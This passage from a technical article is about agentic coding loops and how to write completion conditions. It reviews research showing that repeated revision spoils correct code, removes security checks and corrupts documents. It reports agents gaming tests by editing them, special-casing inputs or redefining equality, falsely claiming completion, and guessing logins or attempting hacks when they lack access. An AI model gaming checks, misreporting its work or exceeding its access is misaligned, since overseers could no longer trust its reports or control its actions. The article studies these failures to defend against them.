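Suppose the work has a 95% chance of being correct. Another iteration raises that chance by 1.6 percentage points at the rates for a current trace, but lowers it by 7.6 points at the rates for neutral text. The repair rates are almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from how often the model breaks working code.

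The break-even points are only rough. If the model had spoiled eight functions instead of four when it had a current trace, the first break-even point would be 94% instead of 97%. The starting states also came only from functions for which the 7B model had already found a correct version, so a small model could repair them. On harder work *a* would be lower, and so would the break-even point.

Another reason to expect a lower break-even point once the tests pass is that a report of passing tests doesn't show the model where any remaining errors are. In the experiment, every wrong version failed a test that the model could see, so the trace pointed to the fault. If an iteration finds and fixes errors that the tests miss only 10% of the time, and the spoiling rate stays at 4/135, the break-even point is 77%. When more than 77% of the work that passes the tests is correct, a general request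 to look for further improvements will do more harm than good on average.

The calculation is much easier when a reliable verifier finds a fault. The work is wrong, so *q* is close to zero, and another iteration makes sense if it has a realistic chance of fixing the fault without using too many resources. The rule doesn't account for those resources, and it treats a result as simply right or wrong, so it is of little use for work whose quality varies by degree.

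### Why good work is harder to improve

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of odds. An iteration helps only if the repair rate exceeds the spoiling rate multiplied by *q*/(1 − *q*). That multiplier is 3 when 75% of the work is correct and 19 when 95% is correct. At 95%, a spoiling rate above 1 in 19 outweighs the repairs even if the model fixes every error.

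He tested pairs of small models on 500 arithmetic problems, having one model solve each problem again after reading the other's worked solution. Llama 3.2 got 83.8% right by itself. After reading Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 correct ones, and its score fell to 67.4%. Mistral got only 34.6% right by itself. After reading Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 correct ones, and its score rose to 85.2%. Llama had started well above its break-even point of 59%, while Mistral had started far below its break-even point of 93%.

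Reitich also reanalyses results that other researchers published in 2024 for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems. GPT-4 had 191 answers right at first and 183 after one round of checking its own work. It must have spoiled at least eight correct answers, and possibly as many as 17, since it could have corrected up to nine wrong ones. In another version of the test, the procedure used the answer key to leave correct answers alone, and the score rose to 195. GPT-4 could therefore correct some of its mistakes, but without the key it spoiled more answers than it corrected.

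Both rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. In another of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material from a second model, the model broke 100. Adding a reviewer's notes or another agent's suggestions can therefore make a loop worse, even when the model and the basic instruction stay the same.

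Anyone who wants to use the rule needs rates for their own loop. They can take a sample of tasks whose results they can check, record whether each result is correct before and after an iteration, and count the four combinations. The sample should resemble the real work, because easy and hard tasks can have very different rates, and an average over one mix of tasks may be wrong for another.

### What an endless loop drifts towards

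The break-even point is also the level that a loop approaches if it never stops. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) proves this for a model that receives only its latest answer and has the same two rates in every round. In the notation used here, with *L* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the probability of a correct answer after *t* rounds is:

```
q(t) = L + (q(0) − L) × (1 − a − b)^t
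```

Suppose each iteration repairs 30% of wrong results and spoils 10% of correct ones. Then *L* is 75%, and each iteration shrinks a batch's distance from *L* by 40%. A batch that starts at 95% correct falls to 87%, then 82%, then 79%. A batch that starts at 40% rises to 54%, then 62%, then 67%. Both approach 75%, where individual results still change because each iteration repairs 7.5% of the batch and spoils another 7.5%.

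A verifier can prevent this drift by taking correct work out of the loop. Later iterations then can't spoil that work, and the share of correct results can keep rising, as it did in *ATLAS*. A harness can also reject changes that fail a check, but when Gao, Yang and Yang tried this, it blocked some useful repairs too.

In real loops, the rates change from round to round. In *ATLAS*, the share of failures removed fell from half in the first round to 4% in the seventh. If the repair rate falls while the spoiling rate stays the same, the break-even point falls with every round. An iteration that was worthwhile at the start can therefore be harmful later, even with the same prompt and model.

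### Security that the tests don't measure

An iteration can leave every test passing and still make the work worse. The best evidence of this is a security study, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025). The study started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, with no person involved between revisions, which produced 400 versions.

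The first versions had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities each. Versions three to seven had 4.7, and versions eight to ten had 6.2. The number of critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% within five iterations, presumably compared with the first revision, because the original code had none. The totals differed widely by prompt:

| What the prompt asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
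|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Better performance | 124 | 37 |
| General improvement, such as "Make this code better" | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

In one example, a function protected a database against SQL injection attacks by keeping user input separate from the command. GPT-4o was asked only in general terms to improve the function. By the second iteration it had removed the protection to simplify the code, and by the fourth the code was building commands by joining pieces of text. In another case, GPT-4o was asked to make code faster and removed a check on memory limits in the first iteration.

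The experiment's design favored a bad result, because the code started with no known vulnerabilities and the count could not end lower than it began. Requests for new features also add code, which creates more places for flaws. But nobody asked for existing protections to be removed, and even the prompts about security reduced the number of vulnerabilities in only 27% of iterations, mostly early ones.

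Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test on 24 Python and Java programs. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 series of revisions had more vulnerabilities than at the start. With three other models, the share that had more critical or high-severity vulnerabilities was 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Because these figures leave out less severe vulnerabilities, they don't show how much better the three models were than GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the average number of serious vulnerabilities fell slightly, although iteration made a minority of programs less secure.

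Chen and colleagues ran a security scanner after each round of GPT-5-Nano's revisions and rejected any version with a new vulnerability. By the scanner's count, no program got worse. They then used another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for weaknesses that the scanner doesn't detect. By this measure, 20.8% of the series of revisions got worse, compared with 12.5% without the scanner.

A scanner looks for known patterns of dangerous code, so it may miss the removal of protective code. In one case, the user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted the function that checked user input. The database command was still in a safe form, so the scanner did not flag the change.

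It is less clear why the scanner would make hidden damage more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. But they measured almost the same number of changed lines with and without the scanner. The gap between 12.5% and 20.8% is eight series in 96, as judged by a model, so it could also be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that a scanner stops the problems it can detect and leaves the others.

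Their own system did better, with hidden damage in 2.1% of series. It first lists the functions and checks that protect the program, then rejects any revision that removes one of them. The drawback was that it rejected 39% of the proposed changes.

### Damage over a long series of edits

A document can lose content just as code can lose its protections. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. They used pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first, so any difference from the original document is damage. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order.

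After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The few models tested to 100 edits all kept losing content, and GPT-5.4 fell below 60%.

The threshold rule helps explain why the losses continued. Each edit ran in a new session, and the model never saw the original again. Once a figure was gone from the ledger, the model could not recover it, so the repair rate, *a*, was close to zero. When *a* is zero, the level the loop approaches is also zero. But the losses slowed. If GPT-5.4 had lost the same share in every pair of edits as in the first, it would have kept only 56% after ten pairs.

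About 80% of the damage happened suddenly, when a single pair of edits destroyed at least a tenth of the document. Between these losses, the models often returned a nearly perfect copy. By the twentieth edit, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had suffered at least one such loss. A person who checks the first few edits and finds nothing wrong therefore learns little about the next fifteen. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved almost the same amount after two edits, 91.5% and 91.1%, but 48.3% and 64.1% after twenty.

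Longer documents also degraded more. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of documents ten times as long. Giving the models tools to edit files and run code didn't help, although Laban and colleagues used only a basic harness and think a better one might. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

Later models will probably do better. GPT-4o preserved only 14.7% in the same test, and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months later. The test was also harsher than most loops, because every step required a substantial change to the document and nothing checked the result before the next step.

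Coding agents have more trouble when the requirements change. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 agents 5 to 15 successive requests on each of 26 projects. Each agent built on its own earlier code, and after every request the tests covered the new requirement and all earlier ones that still applied. The agents had four attempts at each project and passed 46.7% of first rounds, 21.3% of fifth rounds and 7.7% of tenth rounds.

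Part of this decline is built into the scoring, because an attempt that fails one round gets no credit for any later one. Shen and colleagues also had agents attempt each round starting from a correct solution to all the earlier ones. The pass rate then stayed between 52% and 57% from the third round to the eighth. The later requests were therefore not much harder in themselves, and the agents had more difficulty reaching them with their own code still working.

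Agents at every level failed mainly because they missed a requirement. Among the strongest agents, though, 18% of the failures in later rounds involved a new edit that broke something that had worked. Weaker agents rarely had much working code to break.

### Why regressions were rare in agent-built web apps

Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026) reported more favourable results in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*. They used GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, three code editors with built-in agents, to build five kinds of web application from scratch, ranging from a simple note manager to a system for distributing background tasks. Most of the work used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than almost all of those in the other 2026 studies. Even so, every app eventually met its requirements, and they reported that corrections rarely broke anything that had worked.

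Whether regressions happened "rarely" seems to depend on what one counts. The published numbers appear to be totals over three repetitions of each app, which would make 12 regressions in about 68 rounds of correction, or roughly one for every six rounds. But a regression here meant that one requirement stopped working, and each app had many requirements. Eight regressions occurred in the note manager, four in the task system, and none in the other three kinds of app.

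The main difference from the forced revisions was how the researchers ran the loop. They installed each app, tried its functions in a browser, tested its server, restarted it to see whether it had kept its data, and ran the agent's own tests. If they found faults, they sent the agent a list of them with the expected behaviour and asked it to fix only those. They stopped as soon as the app passed every check.

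The agents therefore never had to revise an app that had already passed. Their reports were current because the researchers repeated the checks after each correction. The agents also had few opportunities to do damage, since they made an average of 1.1 to 1.7 corrections per app, compared with ten rounds in the security experiments.

The result holds only for what the researchers checked. They also ran a scanner on the finished server code, and it reported no security problems, but scanners of this kind can miss a deleted safeguard, as happened in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

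## Writing a completion condition

The researchers who built the web apps knew when to stop because they had decided beforehand what each app had to do and how they would check it. For an agent that runs unattended, someone has to write those decisions down. Anthropic's documentation for the `/goal` command recommends that a condition include one measurable end state, a check that proves the agent has reached it, and anything that must not change along the way.

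The end state is a fact about the work, such as a passing build, a file count or an empty queue. The check is the command or procedure that establishes this fact. Anthropic gives the example "`npm test` exits 0", meaning the project's test command finishes without reporting a failure. The constraints, such as "no other test file is modified", cover what the check doesn't measure.

Osmani gives a detailed example of a condition for speeding up a web page. The agent must rework the code that loads a dashboard's data until Lighthouse, Google's tool for measuring web pages, reports a performance score of at least 92 and a load time for the main content of under 1.8 seconds. The agent must not change the interface that other code relies on. Each turn must improve at least one measurement, and the agent stops after two turns in a row without improvement or after ten turns in total.

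Even this condition has gaps. An agent could raise the score by loading less data, because the condition doesn't require the dashboard to show everything it showed before. Lighthouse scores also vary between runs on the same page, so one lucky measurement could end the loop. Macedo recommends requiring several passes in a row instead of one.

### What the check should look at

The check should examine the work itself, because an agent's report of completion is weak evidence. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long programming projects, agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 73% of steps they passed and 52% of steps they failed. If half of all steps fail, such a report raises the chance that a step is correct from 50% to only 58%.

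*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found the same problem on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures. Some agents reported that the job was done after only reading data. These false claims could be detected because AppWorld scores the final state of the database rather than the agent's message.

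A check can also confirm something true that isn't what the user wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". The user's pull request, a proposal to add code to the project, tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy, so the push didn't update it. The agent should have checked the pull request for the changes.

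### One request in five drafts

Suppose seven of a project's 240 tests fail, and a user tells an agent to "clean up the failing tests". The agent could satisfy the literal request by deleting those seven tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file". The request also doesn't say whether the tests or the code are wrong, and only the user can settle that. This example assumes the tests are right and the code is wrong.

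The second draft, "make all the tests pass", at least has a measurable end state, but the agent can still skip the seven tests or change what they expect. In one run that Zhong and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was explicitly told not to modify the tests. It still changed the failing test to require two things to be the same instead of different, and added a comment justifying the change.

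A third draft adds a check and a constraint: "`npm test` exits 0, and nothing under `test/` has changed." The agent can still meet this condition by special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the tests and returns the answers they expect. If a test expects an input of 3 to give 12, the agent can add a line that returns 12 whenever the input is 3. When a test required one value to match two different strings, GPT-5 wrote a new kind of object that counted as equal to any string. An agent could also edit the project's settings, which are outside `test/`, so that the test command skips the difficult files.

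The fourth draft therefore requires all 240 tests to run, protects the settings and forbids special-casing. A script can count tests and compare files, but it can't reliably recognise special-casing, so the user also hides some tests from the agent. Hidden tests also help catch honest mistakes. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test but gave floats (boxes that text flows around) the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 of the hidden ones.

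One problem remains. If one of the seven tests is itself wrong, no honest change to the code will meet the condition, and the agent can only keep trying or cheat. The fifth draft gives it other ways to end:

```
Goal: the billing code does what docs/billing.md describes,
and all 240 tests pass.

Check: run `npm test` on the final version and show the output.
It must exit 0 and report 240 passed, 0 skipped.

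Do not change anything under test/, the test settings, or the public functions of the billing module. Do not write code that recognises particular test inputs.

The run can also end in five other ways. There is nothing to do if all 240 tests pass before the agent changes anything. The task is impossible if a test contradicts `docs/billing.md` or another test, in which case the agent should quote both and stop. The agent is blocked if it needs a password, a permission or a decision, and it should name what it needs and stop rather than look for a way round. The run has stalled if two turns in a row produce no new passing test, and it is out of budget after 15 turns.

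Finish with a report: which ending, what you changed and why,
and anything the user should know.
```

The hidden tests don't appear in the prompt, because the harness runs them after the agent stops. An agent could still meet this condition and miss the purpose in cases that neither the document nor the tests cover. In one database project from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the user wanted the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two index tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but for tables whose keys combined several columns, the code returned before making sure the indexes existed.

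Requests to write tests need an additional safeguard. If the goal is full coverage, meaning that the tests run every line of the code, an agent can reach it with tests that check nothing. Macedo's example condition prevents this by requiring the agent to show that each new test fails on faulty code and passes on the corrected code. The agent writes one test at a time, starting with the least-covered file, and keeps it only if nothing else has broken.

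### Recording how the run ended

The endings in the last draft follow Macedo's list of terminal states, with "impossible" added. They are useful because each calls for a different response:

| Terminal state | What must be true | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The check passes on the final version and the constraints hold | A person reviews or accepts the work |
| Nothing to do | The check passed before the agent changed anything | The harness records the result and leaves the work alone |
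| Impossible | Two requirements contradict each other | A person corrects the test or the goal |
| Blocked | The agent lacks access, information or a decision | A person supplies it and restarts the loop |
| Stalled | Recent turns have made no progress | A person changes the approach or takes over |
| Out of budget | The run reached a hard limit | A person inspects the work before paying for more |
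| Error | A program or service failed | Someone repairs the fault and restarts the loop |

The harness should run the check once before the loop starts. If the check passes, the loop doesn't need to run. If it fails for a reason such as an unreachable database, the agent would use up its turns on a problem it may be unable to fix. The harness should run the check again when the loop ends, whatever stopped it, and record a success only if the check passes.

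Claude Code clears a `/goal` when the agent has met it, but also after certain errors, including a failed login or an exhausted credit balance. A user or script that treats "no active goal" as success would therefore mistake a run that ended in one of these errors for a completed one.

The wording of a limit can cause a similar mistake. Anthropic suggests adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Read literally, "all tests pass or stop after 20 turns" is satisfied at turn 20 even if every test fails. Listing the limit as a separate ending, as the fifth draft does, is safer.

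### The ladder of checks

Some goals allow a stronger check than a test suite, and many allow only a weaker one. Macedo ranks checks on a five-level ladder. He also read all fifty loops in the Loop Library and recorded which level each one mainly relied on:

| Level | Kind of check | Examples | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deterministic test, which always gives the same verdict on the same work | An exit code; output that must match a saved copy | 25 |
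| 2 | Rule | A style checker; a required file format | 10 |
| 3 | Delayed result from real use | A deployment; a customer's response | 3 |
| 4 | Model judge | A second model that scores the work against written criteria | 11 |
| 5 | Human approval | A person who accepts or rejects the result | 1 |

Software can apply the first two levels immediately with nobody present, and 70% of the loops rely on them. Another 22% rely on a model judge, usually a separate model or critic. Macedo's main advice is not to treat a model's opinion as a deterministic test. He found that 74% of the loops name their terminal states and 66% set a goal that a check can verify.

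These figures describe what people write in published loops, since Macedo didn't run any of them. He classified the loops alone, from a single catalogue, and had to infer some entries. People probably take more care over a loop they publish for others to reuse than over a quick instruction.

The ladder ranks checks by how objective they are, not by how well they capture the purpose. Special-cased code passes a level 1 test every time, but a person reading it might quickly notice the trick. A condition can combine levels, with a test for the end state and a model or a person to judge the constraints. Many of the published loops do something similar. Only one relies mainly on human approval, but 36% require it somewhere, mostly before actions that are destructive, cost money or affect the outside world.

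### Work with no usable condition

Some work has no reproducible check. Macedo's examples are "write a Nobel-worthy novel" and new projects where nobody yet knows the right direction. Osmani's is "keep going until this UI design is good", which doesn't specify who judges the design or how.

Part of such a job may still be measurable. Osmani's open-source project doesn't accept translations, because its maintainers can't maintain text in languages they don't speak. An agent can check every incoming contribution against that written rule and close the ones that break it, but Osmani still has to judge the quality of the rest.

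For the part of a task that depends on taste, the user can set a fixed number of passes. "Produce three versions of this page, then stop" has a measurable end state that doesn't depend on quality. The harness should mark the run as "ready for review", and a person then chooses between the versions. The number of passes should be small, because repeated requests for general improvement can spoil good work.

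If the difficult question is whether to do the work at all, a loop is the wrong tool. Osmani once asked an agent to find features his competitors offered and draft the code for them. He read the agent's research but not the code, and almost published some of the changes before he realised they would make the product more complicated for little gain. Tests on the new code wouldn't have caught this, because the mistake was choosing to add the features.

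Reviews and searches are a middle case, because the user can replace "find every bug" with "examine each of these 80 files and record a finding or 'none'". The harness should compare the list with its own log of the files the agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the runs where they hadn't finished it, and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%.

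### When nobody can meet the condition

A condition can look precise and still be impossible to meet, for example because a test contains a typing error. Zhong and colleagues created this situation deliberately by taking tasks from two programming benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written description. They either altered a single expected value (the "one-off" version) or added a test that contradicted an existing one (the "conflicting" version). They told the agents to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated.

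GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. On short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. Making the tests read-only blocks that method, but agents can still use special-casing and false equality. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

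*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the LiveCodeBench version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Every cheat was a special case in the code. No model passed a conflicting task, where a single special case can't satisfy both tests.

#### Whether repeated failure causes cheating

There is mixed evidence that agents cheat only after honest attempts have failed, which would make a loop that keeps sending them back especially risky. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions with feedback instead of one, the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, but honest performance on the original tasks also rose, from 80% to 83%.

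Ghosh looked for the pattern and didn't find it. Half of the cheating had occurred by the fourth step, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. The number of consecutive failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance. An agent that can read a contradictory test may cheat at once, so limiting retries won't prevent all cheating. But Ghosh allowed three submissions and Zhong and colleagues at most ten, so neither study shows what happens after a hundred rounds in a loop.

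#### What a warning can do

A sentence in the prompt can make a large difference. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions with instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Ghosh added a sentence telling the agent not to special-case. All Things How and *Reward Hacking*, two online summaries, report Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with and without a prompt against cheating.

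| Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating without the warning | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | LiveCodeBench, conflicting | over 85% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's coding tasks | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's coding tasks | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's coding tasks | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 37% | 2% |

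The tasks and warnings differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Specific wording may help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence "This session is recorded" also cut Sonnet 5.5's cheats from 22 in 60 tasks to 6.

Warnings can also fail. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 test by the evaluator METR in which 80% of runs cheated, with or without the warning "Please do not cheat". On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time with the warning and 24% without it.

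Anthropic's Ralph plugin relies on a warning in its instruction file, *Ralph Loop Command*, which tells the model to output the completion promise only when the promise is "completely and unequivocally TRUE". The blog post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* quotes a longer version that applies even if the model believes it is stuck or the task is impossible.

The rule against false promises is sound, but if the task is impossible, it leaves the model no honest way to end the loop. The blogger objects on the model's behalf, and reports that Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly described the wording as a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty", though the prompt had invited such an answer by asking for welfare concerns. The practical problem of how to end the loop is a stronger objection. One solution is to use a promise that is true of any proper ending, such as "RUN ENDED, SEE STATUS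 FILE", and have the agent write the terminal state in that file.

#### An explicit way out

On the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues had already told agents to stop if the tests were wrong, but the harness kept returning feedback and prompting another attempt. They then gave agents a phrase, `flag_for_human_intervention`, that ended the run immediately. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks. Switching GPT-5 from a looser prompt to the strict one had only reduced its rate from 66% to 54%. The phrase had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so it doesn't replace protected tests.

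A small pilot by Ghosh suggests the same. With the tests off limits and the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the small model Qwen3.5-4B reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the sentence, it did so in 8 of 12, and in the other four, it declared the work done but disclosed the failure. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

Claude Code's `/goal` has an exit of this kind. The model that evaluates the condition can return the verdict "impossible", which Claude Code records as a failure. An agent may call a task impossible when it is only hard, so the fifth draft requires the agent to quote the two statements that contradict each other, which a person can check quickly.

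Missing access can lead to worse behaviour than a faked test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that opened on a login screen without supplying a password, which rewarded models for guessing one. When Anthropic later tested for this on other tasks, every Claude model it had released tried to obtain a login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. Anthropic has removed those tasks from future training, and lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated audit. Until models reliably stop when they lack access, a loop should have only the credentials its task needs, and its completion condition should accept "blocked" as an ending.

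Evidence also supports the closing report in the fifth draft. After each run, Ghosh asked the agent what it had changed, why, and what the user should know. In all 55 cases of cheating, the agent named the special case. During the runs, before being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 didn't mention it in any of their 52 cases. An agent can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed, but asking for a report takes only one extra model call.

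## Choosing who decides that the work is done

The working agent, a second model, or a test run by the harness can determine whether the work meets the completion condition and the loop may end. Each relies on different evidence. The agent can open any file and run any command, a second model may have only the transcript, and a test examines the work itself but covers only what its author thought of.

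### The agent as its own judge

Agent software often leaves this decision to the agent. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used frameworks determine whether to continue. In 13 of them, the loop ends on a signal that the model generates, such as a reply without a tool call, a call to a special tool like `final_answer`, or a phrase in the text like `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`. In three others, ordinary code makes the decision from recorded events or a count of iterations. The documentation of the remaining framework doesn't make clear which approach it uses. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs, so these counts don't show how common each approach is in agent software generally.

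They also read the source code of five deployed products. In one, the coding agent OpenHands, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. An agent that stops halfway to ask a question gets the same status, although OpenHands has a separate one for agents that are stuck.

Wang and colleagues tested how far such signals can be trusted by adding a reporting requirement to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the telecom tasks, an agent repairs a customer's phone service while another model plays the customer. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, meaning that it needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but still had work to do, or had completed the task. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the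 simulation and reading its state.

Of the eleven models that ran all the telecom tasks, four mostly ignored the instruction and seven followed it in at least 93% of messages. Claude Opus 5 ran most of the tasks. The table shows how often six models chose the right tag, with the GPT models in order of release:

| Model | Right tag while work remained | Right tag after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
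| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The older GPT models usually lost track in the middle of the task, most often by naming a stage they had already passed. GPT-6 Astra made no mistakes at that point, but recognised completion only about half the time. After completion, every wrong tag from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 named an earlier stage, so a loop waiting for "completed" would have kept them working after they had succeeded. But Grok 4.6, also a recent model, chose the right tag in 93% of its messages after completion.

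Part of GPT-6 Astra's low score comes from differing definitions of "completed". It never used that tag in 18 messages on tasks that end with a transfer to a human colleague, where the agent's job is finished but the customer's problem isn't solved. It also withheld the tag in 42 messages that, judging by keywords in the customer's replies, were sent before the customer had confirmed the repair. It got 65 of the remaining 75 messages right. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable when a customer is present, but an unattended loop may have nobody to confirm the work.

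The format of the reports also caused problems. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, so the researchers' strict parser scored all of its tags as wrong. A harness with a parser that strict would never have registered any of GPT-6 Astra's work as finished. The table's figures for the two newest GPT models come from a second reading with the wrapper removed.

Agents also declare completion too soon. In a version of the benchmark without a customer, the run ends when the model calls a `done` tool. One agent called it when the phone's connection measured 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. In runs that ended this way, GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30, though a zero doesn't by itself prove that the agent had claimed success.

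### Reports at fixed points in a task

Conversations in τ²-bench take a different course each time, so the models don't all face the same decisions. For a controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script supplies the history up to a chosen point, such as just after the agent has moved the meeting, and the researchers decide on the right answer before the model replies.

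Six of the seven models in the main comparison reported more reliably once the task was complete than before, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B was right in 97.9% of cases when the task was complete and in 2.9% when one step remained. Here the models rarely named the wrong stage and more often left out the report or called the next tool instead. Claude Opus 5, tested later, scored 98.8% at completion, compared with 63.6% in τ²-bench, so its tendency not to call a finished task complete seems to depend on the setting.

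The researchers then continued the script after the agent had reported completion. The user said thanks, and the instructions no longer required a tag. Seven of nine models added one anyway in 90–100% of cases, and the other two in 63.3% and 79.9%. A repeated "completed" is harmless if the harness only reads the current status. If each one triggers an action, such as sending an invoice or starting the next job, the harness should act on the first and ignore the rest.

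A model can also falsely report completion when it can no longer do the remaining work itself. When one step remained, the researchers removed the tool for that step and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses. Some models may have taken "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do themselves. The same could happen in a real loop if a tool stops working or the agent hands part of the job to another agent.

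Asking the agent a separate question about the state of the task can correct some errors, but it is a poor safeguard against false completion. When models had left out the tag while they still needed information, they answered the question correctly 98% of the time. But when they had wrongly reported completion, they gave the same wrong answer to all 820 follow-up questions.

### What happens when code decides instead

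A further experiment by Wang and colleagues measured what the choice of judge does to the task itself. Eight models worked through the 12 scenarios in a simulated environment, with 576 runs for each way of deciding whether to continue:

| What the harness checks | Tasks completed | Runs ended by a missing tag | Runs left waiting for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's progress tag | 40.8% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
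| Whether the reply contains a tool call | 53.8% | None | 45.5% |
| The state of the environment | 81.1% | None | 18.6% |

False claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs that used tags. Missing tags were a much bigger problem, because the harness ended the session when the agent forgot one. When the harness checked for tool calls instead, an agent that paused to ask a question handed control to a simulated user who had nothing to add, and nearly half the runs stalled there.

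Checking the environment worked best, but the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the check, because correctly finding that the work is unfinished helps only if the agent can do something about it. Whenever the task was unfinished, the harness sent the agent a prompt to continue and to use default values for anything the user hadn't specified. In the other two set-ups, the user's messages included the same permission to use defaults. When the harness's prompt omitted that permission, success fell to 40.8%, no better than with tags.

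### How Claude Code's `/goal` uses a second model

According to Anthropic, a `/goal` in Claude Code runs as follows:

1. The user types `/goal` and a completion condition. Claude Code starts a turn immediately, with the condition as the prompt.
2. Claude works until its turn ends.
3. Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, the evaluator.
4. The evaluator returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", with a short reason.
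5. After "not yet met", Claude starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. After "met" or "impossible", Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved or failed.

The evaluator can't run commands or open files. It sees only the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the evaluator can check there. For example, it can check whether tests pass by reading the output of Claude's test run.

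The transcript may contain a true result that no longer applies. Suppose Claude runs the tests, they pass, and it then edits one more file. If the evaluator overlooks the edit, it will accept untested code. Requiring a test run on the final version, as in the billing example, reduces this risk, but the evaluator still has to notice whether the test run or the edit came last.

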